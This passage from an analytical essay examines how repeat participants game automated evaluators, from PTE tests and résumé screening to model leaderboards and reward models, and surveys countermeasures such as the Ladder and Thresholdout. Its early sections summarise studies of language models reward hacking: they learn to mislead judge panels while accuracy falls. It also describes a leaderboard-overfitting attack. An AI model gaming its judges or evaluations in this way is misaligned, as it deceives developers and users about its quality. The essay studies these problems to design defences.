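Several judges should be harder to fool than one if they make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging n reward models whose errors cancel out shrinks the gap to an ideal judge in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the average keeps that bias.

In Zhou's data, the judges accepted the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Before training, Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 24% of the time, but they did so 44% of the time, and 55% after the model had trained with its own judgments alone. In runs that used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge outside the panel also accepted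 more of them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged four judges' scores and got a smoother reward, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy in mathematics fell. A panel makes the reward harder to game but doesn't remove the incentive. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a trick tied to one particular answer doesn't carry over beyond the training set, while one tied to a form of answer spreads to new questions, as PTE templates do.

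### Retraining the judge

A fixed judge becomes less reliable during training because the model soon writes answers unlike those the judge learned from. Developers can collect new judgments on the latest answers and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new judge for each, would add β × d × log k to the gold score. The second round would add 0.69 × β × d, but the fourth would add only 0.29 × β × d.

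*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with small models over four rounds and found broadly the same pattern. Gaming declined, though a little remained at the end, and the gains faded after about three rounds. Training the judge on the judgments from every round worked much better than using only the newest. Models that learned bad behaviour early often kept it, so restarting from the original model was safer, though it lost some progress.

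Yang and colleagues tried a way to refresh the rubric that takes fewer resources. At each step, they dropped a random 30% to 50% of its criteria from the score so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Dropping about half reduced the largest model's fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. This slowed gaming but didn't stop it, probably in part because the same criteria kept coming back.

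*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) proposes a method closer to Pearson's template detector: a second model searches recent answers for new tricks and adds a penalty for each. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating the judge is not enough if the model and judge merely stabilize around gaming that is harder to see.

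### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the model from moving as far from its starting point, but the answers at any given distance were no better. Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent gaming. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the penalty limits how much the model changes but not in which direction.

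Other results are more favorable to such limits. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the KL penalty worked reasonably well, but that steering the model away from solutions whose reward depends sharply on small changes to its parameters usually worked better, especially with a weak reward model.

Stopping training early is a good remedy if the developer can tell when quality peaks, but the training score keeps rising past that point. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to good answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked.

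### What carries over to people

People and models differ most clearly in how many attempts they make. Twelve PTE sittings, treated as best-of-n selection, give a KL of about 1.6. With the invented constants above, that is still on the rising part of the curve, where a higher score comes with better work. A broker with thousands of clients could get much further along the curve. People can also learn from far fewer attempts than a model (one homework assignment, for the Simmons family), because they can read the rules and reason about them.

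During training, marking an answer of ordinary length costs a fraction of a cent at the prices Yang and colleagues list for GPT-4o-mini. Tuning an abstract with a rented model also costs less than a cent per review. A PTE candidate, by contrast, has to sit a whole test and wait for the result. The training results are therefore a better guide to AI peer review and résumé screening, where participants can practise on a similar model, than to a supervised exam.

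The transfer of errors probably also occurs in hiring and conference review, since employers and conferences use the same kinds of model as judges. But applicants lack the developer's motive to stop. A developer wants good answers and will end training when their quality peaks, if she can find that point, while an applicant who needs a job has every reason to keep raising the score after the application has stopped improving.

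Training also has no losing rival, because each answer competes only with other answers from the same model. Gaming therefore harms the developer and later the users, and these experiments can't show that repeat participants gain by making rivals worse off. The model does face rivals once the developer enters it in a contest. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing test, the model that had learned to mislead its judge scored above Gemini 2.5.

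## Who captured the gains across the cases

No one has shown that experienced participants in any of the six cases took places from people whose work was at least as good. Research on securities arbitration comes close to that standard, which is level three on the scale set out earlier, but no study of an AI evaluator does. The cases do show who was in a position to gain.

| | English tests | Résumé screening | AI peer review | Web search | Model leaderboards | Reward models |
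|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed | 12 a year | Usually one per job, across many jobs | One per paper, with caps at some conferences | No limit | No limit except capacity | Over a million in one run |
| Feedback per attempt | An overall score and four skill scores | An invitation or silence | A written review, sometimes a score | The whole ranking and every rival's page | A rating and users' questions | A score for every answer |
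| Access to a copy | Only rough stand-ins | Similar models for rent | Similar models for rent | The live engine | Private tests on the live site | The judge itself |
| Cost of adapting | Test fees, coaching and practice | Little or nothing | $0.25 to about $1 a paper | Staff time or agency fees | Building another variant | A fraction of a cent per answer |
| Brokers | Many coaches | Résumé services and writing tools | None in the studies | A large industry | None in the studies | None |
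| Who gained | Coaches, and probably clients with new templates | Users of good AI tools, in simulations | Authors who tuned papers, in experiments | Agencies and sites with a reputation to rent out | Large providers | Nobody for long |
| Who lost | Not measured | Applicants without AI, in simulations | Not measured | Smaller sites, by their own account | Probably small laboratories | Developers and users |
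| Evidence | Level two | Level one | Level one, and nearly two for hidden instructions | Level two | Level two | Level one |

In an English test, unlike a ranking, one candidate's pass doesn't make another fail. But it can still keep someone else from getting a visa if the country has fewer visas than qualified applicants.

### Where the gains went

Large incumbents kept their gains when they had something that rivals couldn't copy. On Arena, this was private testing. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker provider that tested several variants could finish ahead of a stronger one that entered a single model. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of Arena's data, 68 times as much as the leading academic and nonprofit laboratories combined. Providers that ran their own models also saw every question users asked those models. Providers whose models ran on another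 company's servers often had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% share.

Size gives less protection in web search, where small sites can copy a page that ranks well and Google can take away the value of an established site's reputation, as it did with Forbes.

Brokers have the most to sell where participants see few results and can't practise on a copy of the evaluator, as with PTE. Participants can also pool what they know without a broker. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) mentions self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Web search doesn't fit this explanation of brokers well, because its feedback is plentiful and free, yet SEO is the largest broker business of all. This is presumably because agencies also sell labour and Google's updates keep making old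 knowledge outdated.

Cheap tools spread the gains more widely in hiring, where the weakest writers on Freelancer.com benefited most from the letter-writing tool. But Cui and colleagues point out that the site caps the number of applications a worker can send, and the cap depends on the worker's membership plan. A worker with a higher cap can send the same kind of machine-written letter to more employers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the style that dominant models favor could become entrenched among applicants over repeated hiring rounds, but they have no data on repeated rounds.

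When everyone adapts, the gains can disappear even though participants still have to make the effort. *C-SEO Bench* simulated this for retail and video-game searches, using its two best page-editing methods. Early adopters rose significantly in the rankings, but the average gain fell steadily as others joined and reached zero at full adoption. The zero is partly arithmetic, because the average position in a list of ten is always 5.5. Average position also doesn't show whether readers benefited from the edits. Employers apparently did benefit in the 2021 experiment with a grammar and style checker, and clearer writing remains useful even if every applicant has the same checker.

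### Paying to pass

Economists and computer scientists study this kind of competition as *strategic classification*. An evaluator anticipates how people will respond to its rule for accepting or rejecting them, and chooses and publishes the rule with that in mind. Participants then change their *features*, the facts about them that the rule uses, if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. In the basic version, these changes don't affect a person's true quality, so all adaptation is gaming.

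Suppose a place on a course is worth $1,000 to each applicant. Applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, and true quality in each group is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Anyone at 60 or above is qualified. Raising a score by one point costs members of A $50 and members of B $100, perhaps because A's members live near good coaches. A's members will therefore pay for up to 20 extra points and B's for up to 10.

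| Pass mark | Lowest true quality that passes in A | Lowest true quality that passes in B | Mistakes | Average cost of passing for a qualified person in A | The same in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | Unqualified people pass in both groups | $0 | $0 |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | Unqualified people pass in A | $62.50 | $125 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | Unqualified people pass in A, qualified people fail in B | $141 | $281 |
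| 80 | 60 | 70 | Qualified people fail in B | $250 | $500 |

A pass mark of 70 separates qualified from unqualified members of group B perfectly, and a mark of 80 does the same for group A. Every mark from 70 to 80 produces the same number of mistakes, and all of them favour A. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this bias is general. An evaluator's best mark lies in the range from one group's perfect mark to the other's, however it weighs wrongful passes against wrongful failures. The only possible mistakes in that range are passing unqualified members of the group that can raise its scores more easily and failing qualified members of the other. The evaluator can't avoid this even if it knows how easily each person can raise their score, because it has to apply one rule to both groups.

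The last two columns show what Milli and colleagues call the *social burden*, the average amount a qualified person would have to spend to pass, including people for whom passing costs more than it is worth. They prove that making an evaluator more accurate than it would be with a rule that ignores gaming must raise the social burden. The difference between the groups also grows, from $62.50 at a pass mark of 70 to $250 at 80.

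Milli and colleagues applied the theory to 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the pass mark to guard against gaming therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups, even if gaining a point is equally hard for both. The researchers used real scores but made assumptions about how hard they are to raise.

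*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) shows that an evaluator could accept the same share of each group and still leave one group spending more. One of its examples is an admissions test that applicants can retake, submitting only their best score, where every sitting takes time and money. PTE candidates who pay for several sittings are in the same position.

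### When help raises the pass mark

One possible remedy is to subsidize the group with higher costs. Suppose the evaluator in the example starts with a pass mark of 70 and then pays half of group B's costs, so that a point costs members of either group $50. It can then raise the pass mark to 80 and sort both groups perfectly.

Only the evaluator is better off. The same members of group B pass as before, but they pay more. Someone with a true quality of 65 used to buy five points for $500 and now buys 15 for $750. Someone at 75 used to pay nothing and now pays $250. Group A's unqualified members lose their places, and many of its qualified members pay more as well.

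Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can have this effect even when the evaluator chooses the subsidy and pass mark that suit it best. In one of their examples, the evaluator pays 44% of group B's costs and raises the pass mark from 0.398 to 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some qualified members of group B who used to pass now fail. For a member of group B with an original score of 0.35, the cost of passing rises from about 47% to about 99% of what the place is worth, even after the subsidy.

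This can happen, but an evaluator can prevent it by keeping the old standard when it introduces the subsidy. The two-ticket scheme, in which the employer rewrites every résumé, is a subsidy of this kind, and its guarantee holds only if the pass mark stays the same.

### Knowing different parts of the rule

Repeat players have an advantage largely because real evaluators don't publish their full rules. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models people who work out a hidden rule from the results of friends and acquaintances who applied earlier. Each group can learn only about features that differ among its own members. If nobody in an applicant's circle has listed a second language, the applicant can't tell from their results how much one counts.

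The model measures true improvement rather than gaming, and its evaluator aims to help everyone improve. When both groups have the same costs, the gap between their improvements can't exceed a measure of how much the parts of the rule visible to each group differ, but it can be much smaller. In a simulation based on Taiwanese credit records, this measure was similar for groups split by age (0.50) and by education (0.52). The gap in improvement was 0.34 for age and 0.05 for education. Unequal information can lower a group's true quality only if one group's costs aren't a fixed multiple of the other's.

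People can also have wrong information, and acting on it can hurt those with low costs most. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, study participants who take an unreliable tip at face value. With a single feature, their result reduces to:

average net gain = (θ² − σ²) ÷ 2a

Here θ is the feature's real weight, σ is the typical error in the tip, and *a* reflects how quickly the feature gets harder to change as the change grows. If the error is larger than the real weight, participants lose on average. Participants with a low *a* lose more because they can act on the tip more heavily. One example is a PTE candidate who can pay for a long course of bad coaching.

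In the version of the model where participants allow for a tip's unreliability, they fare better, and the gap between groups is often smallest when the evaluator reveals only part of its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) also shows that hiding the current rule can make the evaluator's decisions worse if people learn from older versions.

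### A fixed number of places

A conference or an interview shortlist has limited places, unlike a pass mark, which any number of people can reach. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) models competition for limited places. When the same improvement takes everyone the same effort, nobody's effort changes who gets in. Better applicants near the cutoff work just hard enough that it isn't worthwhile for those below to overtake them. Like the four shops that all paid for rewrites, the applicants put in the effort and keep their original order.

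Liu and colleagues then add chance to the rewards. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places worth $1,000 each. If the top 20 get in, moving from 21st to 20th is worth $1,000. If the school instead draws 20 names at random from the top 40, everyone in the draw has a 50% chance, and moving from 41st to 40th is worth $500. Applicants near the cutoff therefore have less reason to spend.

When one group has better schools or other resources, random selection also reduces the welfare gap between equally skilled people who qualify for the draw. Under some conditions, including more people in the draw increases the number admitted from the disadvantaged group.

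A simple draw hurts the school by lowering the average score of those it admits. But in this model effort makes applicants better, as studying harder does. The school would lose less by discouraging effort that only gamed the score. The researchers also found cases in which a more complex scheme, with two different chances of admission above the lowest cutoff, served the school better than taking the top scorers.

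### What the cases bear out

The best-supported prediction is that a tactic gives less of an advantage as more people adopt it. The page edits in the *C-SEO Bench* simulation and the tailored letters on Freelancer.com both fit this prediction. No study has followed a real competition until everyone had adapted and the original order returned.

Evidence from cases where some participants could adapt more easily than others also fits, but it is less conclusive. A cheap writing tool helped weak writers most, which would be expected if it removed part of their disadvantage. Large providers tested the most variants on Arena, but they also tend to build the strongest models, so it is unclear how much of their high ratings came from being able to test variants more easily.

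Australia's new PTE requirements are a poor test of what happens when an evaluator raises its standard, because the new scores came from matching PTE to another test, and nobody recorded what qualified candidates spent on passing before and after the change. No case tests the subsidy result either, since that would require an evaluator that helped one group and then reset its pass mark.

The most important prediction for repeat participants is also untested. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) criticises earlier models for reducing a long relationship to a single response, when people usually adapt over many rounds. Nobody has published results that both separate participants by experience and include an independent measure of quality.

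### The data that would settle it

A decisive study would link all submissions by the same person or organisation under a pseudonym, including withdrawn entries and private tests. It would record how many earlier attempts each participant had made and any coach, agency or writing tool they had used. Human assessors would mark a random sample without using an AI model, seeing the evaluator's scores or knowing which participants were experienced. Participants would never see these marks.

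The researchers could then compare how much the two kinds of score rose. They would also need first-time participants from the same dates, in case the evaluator had become more lenient towards everyone. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| | Rise in evaluator's score | Rise in independent mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, from first attempt to fifth | 12 | 5 | 7 |
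| First-timers, over the same period | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Returning participants improved by five points in the independent marks and by twelve in the evaluator's scores. Three points of that seven-point gap also appeared among first-timers, so an estimated four points came from gaming that participants learned through experience.

Such a study would need about 250 experienced participants and 250 newcomers to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap between the groups, if the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 8 points across participants. It would need more people if the assessors disagreed a lot.

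People who succeed early usually stop, so those who make a fifth attempt are an unusual group. Pearson could deal with this by offering randomly chosen volunteers extra practice tests, scored by its real software, and comparing their later results with those of the other volunteers. Because the offers are random, money and talent can't explain the difference. Random offers would also help deal with practice on rented models, which doesn't appear in an evaluator's records.

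To find out who lost, researchers would rerank the entries by the independent marks and list the people who would have won a place but didn't. Human marks are noisy too, so some people would be on the list by luck. A second set of marks from different assessors would show how many. If newcomers still made up a larger share of the list than of the applicants, and the people who took their places got in by gaming the evaluator, that would be level-three evidence.

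In web search, the result also depends on how many rivals adapt. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI answer engines, recommends running separate trials in which 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the competing pages are edited. Researchers could then measure how much an edited page gains and how much its unedited rivals lose.

Evaluators already hold much of the necessary data. Pearson can identify candidates who retake its test, and Arena knows how many private variants each provider has entered. They would still need to add the independent marking.

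## Which countermeasures have held up

No one has run such a study yet, so the case for any countermeasure rests on theory and partial evidence. These are enough to compare how much each countermeasure burdens honest participants, whether it narrows the gap between repeat and one-shot participants, and how long it works. Limits on feedback are the best understood, because researchers have worked out mathematically how much a participant can learn from a series of scores.

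### Sixty per cent from guesswork

Suppose a contest has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the organiser keeps the answers secret. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers and sees the accuracy of each. The scores cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the best list scores about 51.6%.

She can do much better by combining the lists. Those that scored above 50% are right on about 50.4% of the questions on average, and those that scored below 50% become just as accurate if she reverses every answer in them. She then takes the majority answer from all 1,000 lists on each question. The average edge is only about 0.4 points per list, but much of the randomness cancels out over 1,000 lists, and the majority is right on about 60% of the questions. If she discards the lists that scored below 50% instead of reversing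 them, she gets about 57%. On new questions, either method would be right half the time.

For k lists and n questions, as long as k is much smaller than n, the result is roughly

measured accuracy = 50% + 32% × √(k/n)

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) described this attack on machine-learning competition rankings. In the paper's simulation, the public ranking used 4,000 of 12,000 answers. The contestant's public score kept improving while her accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed no better than a coin toss. Rounding the published scores is a weak defence, because the attack still works when each score is off by as much as 1.6 points.

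The attack requires only a large number of scores, not insight into the subject or the evaluator. A one-shot participant therefore can't use it.

### Publishing only real improvements

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, changes what the organiser publishes:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and records each contestant's best score so far.
2. When a new entry arrives, the organiser scores it on the secret answers.
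3. If it beats the contestant's best by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise the organiser shows the old best score again.

With a step of one point, a contestant can receive a new score only about 100 times, however often she enters. Every other reply repeats a score she has already seen. Random lists stop producing improvements even sooner, because each lucky list raises the score the next one must beat.

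The theory concerns the gap between the best score on display and the true accuracy of the contestant's best entry. Under ordinary scoring, the attack makes this gap grow like √(k/n). Under the Ladder, it can't exceed a constant times

(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

The number of entries, k, now appears only inside a logarithm. No method can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times √(log k ÷ n), which leaves some room to improve on an error that shrinks like 1/n^(1/3). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a randomised version whose error shrinks like 1/n^0.4.

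These guarantees are conservative. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 entries, Blum and Hardt's full formula, at the best step size, guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 16 points of the true score, with 95% confidence. That margin is larger than the 10 points the attack gains under ordinary scoring. But it grows slowly as entries increase. After a million entries, the Ladder's margin is still only 19 points, while an attacker under ordinary scoring could have worked out practically every answer. In simulation, the Ladder did far better than its guarantee. Even against an attack adapted to it, its scores were off by no more than chance would explain.

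The Ladder does little harm to honest contestants. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real entries from a competition on judging photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size from the standard error of the difference between two entries. In the top ten of the final ranking, only the sixth and eighth places changed. But few entries in that competition were overfitted, meaning that they fit the test data better than they fit new data, so the replay did not test how well the Ladder protects against overfitting.

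Brokers are a bigger problem because the Ladder keeps a separate record for each contestant, so someone with ten accounts gets ten sets of improvements. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a coach with a hundred clients would require a hundred times as much. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that keeps one record for each place in the ranking, which removes the benefit of extra accounts.

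### A holdout that survives reuse

A data analyst has a similar problem when she works alone. She builds a model on one set of data and checks it on another, the holdout. If she checks many versions and keeps those that do well, the holdout gradually stops being an independent test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout that lets her keep using it:

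1. The analyst works freely with the training data but can't see the holdout.
2. She submits a model, and the procedure measures its accuracy on both sets.
3. If the two figures agree to within a threshold, blurred by random noise, she gets back only the training figure.
4. If they differ by more, she gets the holdout figure with noise added, and the procedure deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

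An analyst whose models hold up learns almost nothing about the holdout, because she already knew the training figure. Information leaks only when she has overfitted, and the budget caps how often that can happen. Leaving out slower-growing terms, the holdout has to be about this large:

size of holdout ∝ log(number of checks) × √(budget) ÷ (allowed error)²

She can therefore make an enormous number of checks as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Quadrupling the budget doubles the data needed.

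Dwork and colleagues compared Thresholdout with an ordinary holdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 records for training and 10,000 for the holdout, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label best and pointed the same way in both sets. The resulting model could not beat 50% accuracy on new data, but the ordinary holdout put it at over 63%. Thresholdout's estimates stayed close to the true accuracy. When the researchers made 20 attributes slightly informative, Thresholdout did not prevent the analyst from finding a good model.

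The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. For 1,000 checks accurate to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, the proven formula requires a holdout of about seven million records. An essay test or a conference has far fewer. A shared budget could also favour repeat participants, since a few heavy users might exhaust it before a newcomer uses any of it.

A more basic limit is that neither method removes the style bias described in the first section. They only stop people from exploiting luck in a particular set of test items. If a grader rewards long words, an essay with longer words gets a higher score on new questions too, and both methods would correctly report the improvement in score.

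### How much overfitting real competitions show

Few contestants seem to adapt to the scores they see during a contest. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle splits its secret answers into two parts. Contestants see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and the other part decides the winners. If contestants had adapted to the visible scores, their results should have dropped on the hidden part.

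Accuracy typically dropped by less than one percentage point between the visible and hidden test items, even among the top entries. The clear exceptions usually had very small test sets, one with only 90 visible items, or non-random splits. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that models trained for ImageNet, an image test, ranked in nearly the same order on new images, despite years of heavy reuse of the test.

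In the four largest accuracy competitions, Roelofs and colleagues also compared contestants' first entries with the top tenth of all entries. The gaps between visible and hidden scores were least surprising for first entries and most surprising for the top tenth. Adaptation through experience would produce this pattern, but so would luck, because the researchers chose the top tenth by visible score and lucky scores tend not to repeat.

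Blum and Hardt suggest why overfitting is so rare. A contestant who reacts only when a new entry is clearly better is using the Ladder without knowing it. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, but Roelofs and colleagues say their findings cast doubt on whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

That goes a little too far, because Kaggle's prizes depend on the hidden part. A contestant who games the visible ranking wins nothing, so the small drop may partly reflect a weaker motive to game it. Leaderboards without a hidden check look worse. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) cites an audit of a public leaderboard for predicting how drugs behave in the body. The audit found that the public test data had influenced the choice of model in leading entries. It also found data leaks and results that others could not reproduce. *On Hyperparameter Tuning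 on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that the same auditors got a single model into the top ranks by deliberately tuning it on the test data.

### Tests drawn at random

An evaluator can also keep participants from knowing what the next test will contain. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for benchmarks of AI models. In its analysis, the evaluator wants models to do well on every task that matters to society but has tests for only some of those tasks. The developer, who may know of tasks the evaluator has never thought of, trains whatever model will get the best score.

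Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed, published list of tests that leaves something out, there is a possible set of missing tasks for which the developer's best choice is not the best one for society. For example, if the list covers mathematics and English but some users need medical advice in Swahili, the developer skips training for Swahili because it takes effort and adds nothing to the score. This is a worst-case result, since a developer who improves a model's medical advice in English may also improve its advice in Swahili.

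Suppose the evaluator keeps its tests secret and draws one at random. The developer has to prepare for each task in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to come up. If she thinks Swahili medicine might be tested, she will train for it, even if the evaluator has no such test. Her model then falls short of the best possible one by at most 4B times the distance between her beliefs about the test and the real importance of each task, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a single task. When her beliefs match the tasks' real importance, the shortfall is zero.

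This works only while the developer is unsure. After each round she sees which tasks the evaluator used, and she shifts her effort towards tasks of that kind. Truong and colleagues assume that she starts out knowing every task and how much each one matters. After m revealed tasks out of |F|, they prove that

shortfall ≤ 4B × m ÷ (m + |F|)

The fraction is the weight a rational developer gives to what she has seen rather than to her initial beliefs. With 1,000 tasks, each scored from 0 to 100, B can be as high as 100 points.

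| Tasks revealed | Largest possible shortfall under the bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 points |
| 50 | 19 points |
| 100 | 36 points |
| 200 | 67 points |
| 333 | 100 points |

No shortfall can exceed 100 points, so the bound stops being informative once about 333 tasks have been revealed. The model may still be useful then, because the bound is an upper limit and real losses could be far smaller. Under the bound, the evaluator's protection depends on how many tasks remain unseen relative to the number revealed. With 2,000 tasks, the bound stops being informative after about 667.

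### Precise scores use up the secret

The obvious way to make a secret last is to reveal fewer tasks each time, but a score based on few tasks is mostly luck. If one model's scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over k tasks has a standard error of about 20 ÷ √k. A weekly leaderboard drawing from 1,000 tasks would face these choices:

| Tasks per week | Standard error | Weeks until 333 tasks are revealed |
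|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 333 |
| 4 | 10 points | 83 |
| 25 | 4 points | 13 |
| 100 | 2 points | 3 |

Halving the error in a score takes four times as many tasks, so a fixed supply of secret tasks runs out in a quarter of the time. If the top models are two points apart, the evaluator can't both rank them reliably and keep its tests unfamiliar for a year.

Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best compromise. With these figures, and an evaluator that replaces a tenth of its task mix every week, the formula gives about two tasks a week, which leaves a standard error of 14 points, far too large for a working leaderboard. The formula adds the variance of the score to the loss from specialisation, as if a unit of each did equal harm, so it is useful for seeing which way the best number of tasks shifts, but not for choosing that number.

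The developer learns which kinds of task the evaluator favours, so writing fresh questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. PTE coaches similarly built templates that fit any essay question. The evaluator has to find kinds of task that its test neglects, for example from complaints about models that scored well but failed in use. In the theory, if the evaluator shifts a tenth of its test towards such gaps each round, the imbalance falls to about 35% of its initial size after ten rounds and 10% after 22, plus a remainder caused by imprecise corrections.

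In simulations based on questions from an existing benchmark, the loss kept growing when the evaluator made no corrections, and grew faster when it revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator made corrections, the loss peaked and then declined. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. New tasks are available, but adding them takes work. HELM, a well-known collection of tests for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

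### Whether to publish the rule

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests are harder to audit and make the evaluator less accountable. Secrecy can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect, when they can't work out the hidden rule but others can.

There are good arguments for secrecy. If Pearson published its list of known templates and the threshold for an automatic zero, coaches could check every new template before selling it. Spammers could do the same with their pages if Google published the signals it uses to detect spam. In the model by Avasarala and colleagues, revealing only part of a rule was often the better choice, which gives secrecy some support.

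One argument for publishing the scoring rule is that it helps people who take a test only once. They can't infer the rule from their results, and they may not be able to pay a coach who has worked it out. A published rule gives them, for free, part of what repeat participants had to learn. Openness also lets outsiders find faults, as Perelman did once he could test e-rater. Keeping questions secret doesn't help when the weakness is in the judge, as with the meaningless reply that topped AlpacaEval.

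Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what is being kept secret. Nobody can infer a random draw from earlier results, so keeping next week's questions private treats veterans and newcomers alike, at least until the veterans have seen a large part of the pool. But every score reveals a little about a fixed rule, so the people with the most scores, or the money to buy other people's experience, learn it first. Whoever runs the evaluator therefore has good reason to publish the criteria and examples of good work, and to keep the questions, detection lists and thresholds private. Independent auditors could inspect the private part under a duty of confidentiality.

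Published criteria help people who want to game them, but coaches would probably have worked out most of the criteria anyway, and candidates without a coach would not have.

### Refreshes and human checks

Refreshes have the longest record of any countermeasure and show the clearest pattern. They work at first, then wear off. Pearson's detector caught more templates after each release, then fewer as candidates switched to new ones. Google's updates removed affiliate spam for weeks or months. Retraining a reward model kept helping for about three rounds.

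The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends a low-effort version for contests, in which the organiser prepares several test sets in advance and releases one for practice after every round. This prevents people from adapting to particular questions but doesn't fix any weakness in the scoring rule. Organisers can also build each new test from whatever current models get wrong, but *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress on such tests can stall after a few rounds.

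Refreshing the evaluator can widen the gap it is meant to close between repeat and one-shot participants, because one-shot participants are usually the last to hear of the change. Announcing the change to everyone at the same time would help, and it has almost no downside if the announcement covers the criteria but not the detection list.

Human checks last longer when people decide the result than when they only monitor the software. The best example is the GRE, where e-rater only checked the human mark. Pearson's markers, by contrast, leave delivery to the software, so they don't check for tricks aimed at it.

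People also have to repeat these checks, because Dietz warns that a one-off human check may leak into the data used to train later models. She argues that human judgment is useful even when nobody is gaming the evaluation. A language model can distinguish systems only by qualities it can detect, so as systems improve, it may become unable to distinguish good systems from the best ones.

Human review takes time and money, so honest participants face higher fees or slower results. A conference with 30,000 papers can't easily find more reviewers, but its organisers could reserve human review for borderline decisions and a random sample of the rest.

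### Held-out checks

A held-out check helps most when it decides the outcome. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on items for which they never received a score, as Kaggle does for its prizes. This removes most of what repeat participants can gain from extra attempts, because those attempts reveal nothing about the items used for the ranking. Honest participants lose only some certainty about where they stand during the contest.

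Kaggle's hidden items come with correct answers, which most evaluators don't have. Holding back some essay questions would not help if the same software marks them, since a template that gets undeserved marks on one question will get them on the next. The evaluator then has to hold back a different judge as well as different questions. A second AI model may not be different enough, as the experiments on reward models showed.

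Each check also wears out with use. Once participants have seen their results on it, it becomes one more source of feedback.

### Attempt limits

In the guessing example, a cap of 100 entries would cut the contestant's measured accuracy from 60% to about 53%, and a cap of ten to 51%. Limits matter more when each score is noisy. Lowering the PTE cap from twelve sittings to three would more than halve the chance that the borderline candidate described earlier passes by luck.

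A cap of three would also hurt an honest candidate who was ill or nervous, and anyone whose English really improves during the year. A visa office could instead leave attempts uncapped and average a candidate's last three results, rather than counting only the best. Luck would then help much less, though a candidate who was still improving would have to wait for the average to catch up.

Limits narrow the gap only if they are the same for everyone, which they aren't at AISTATS. They also don't stop participants from practicing on a rented copy of the evaluator, and a coach can pool results from many clients who each stay within the limit.

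### Disclosure of every attempt

If a company tests 27 versions of a model and publishes one score, readers who know about the other 26 can allow for luck. Neither Arena nor any evaluator in the other cases has tried full disclosure, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

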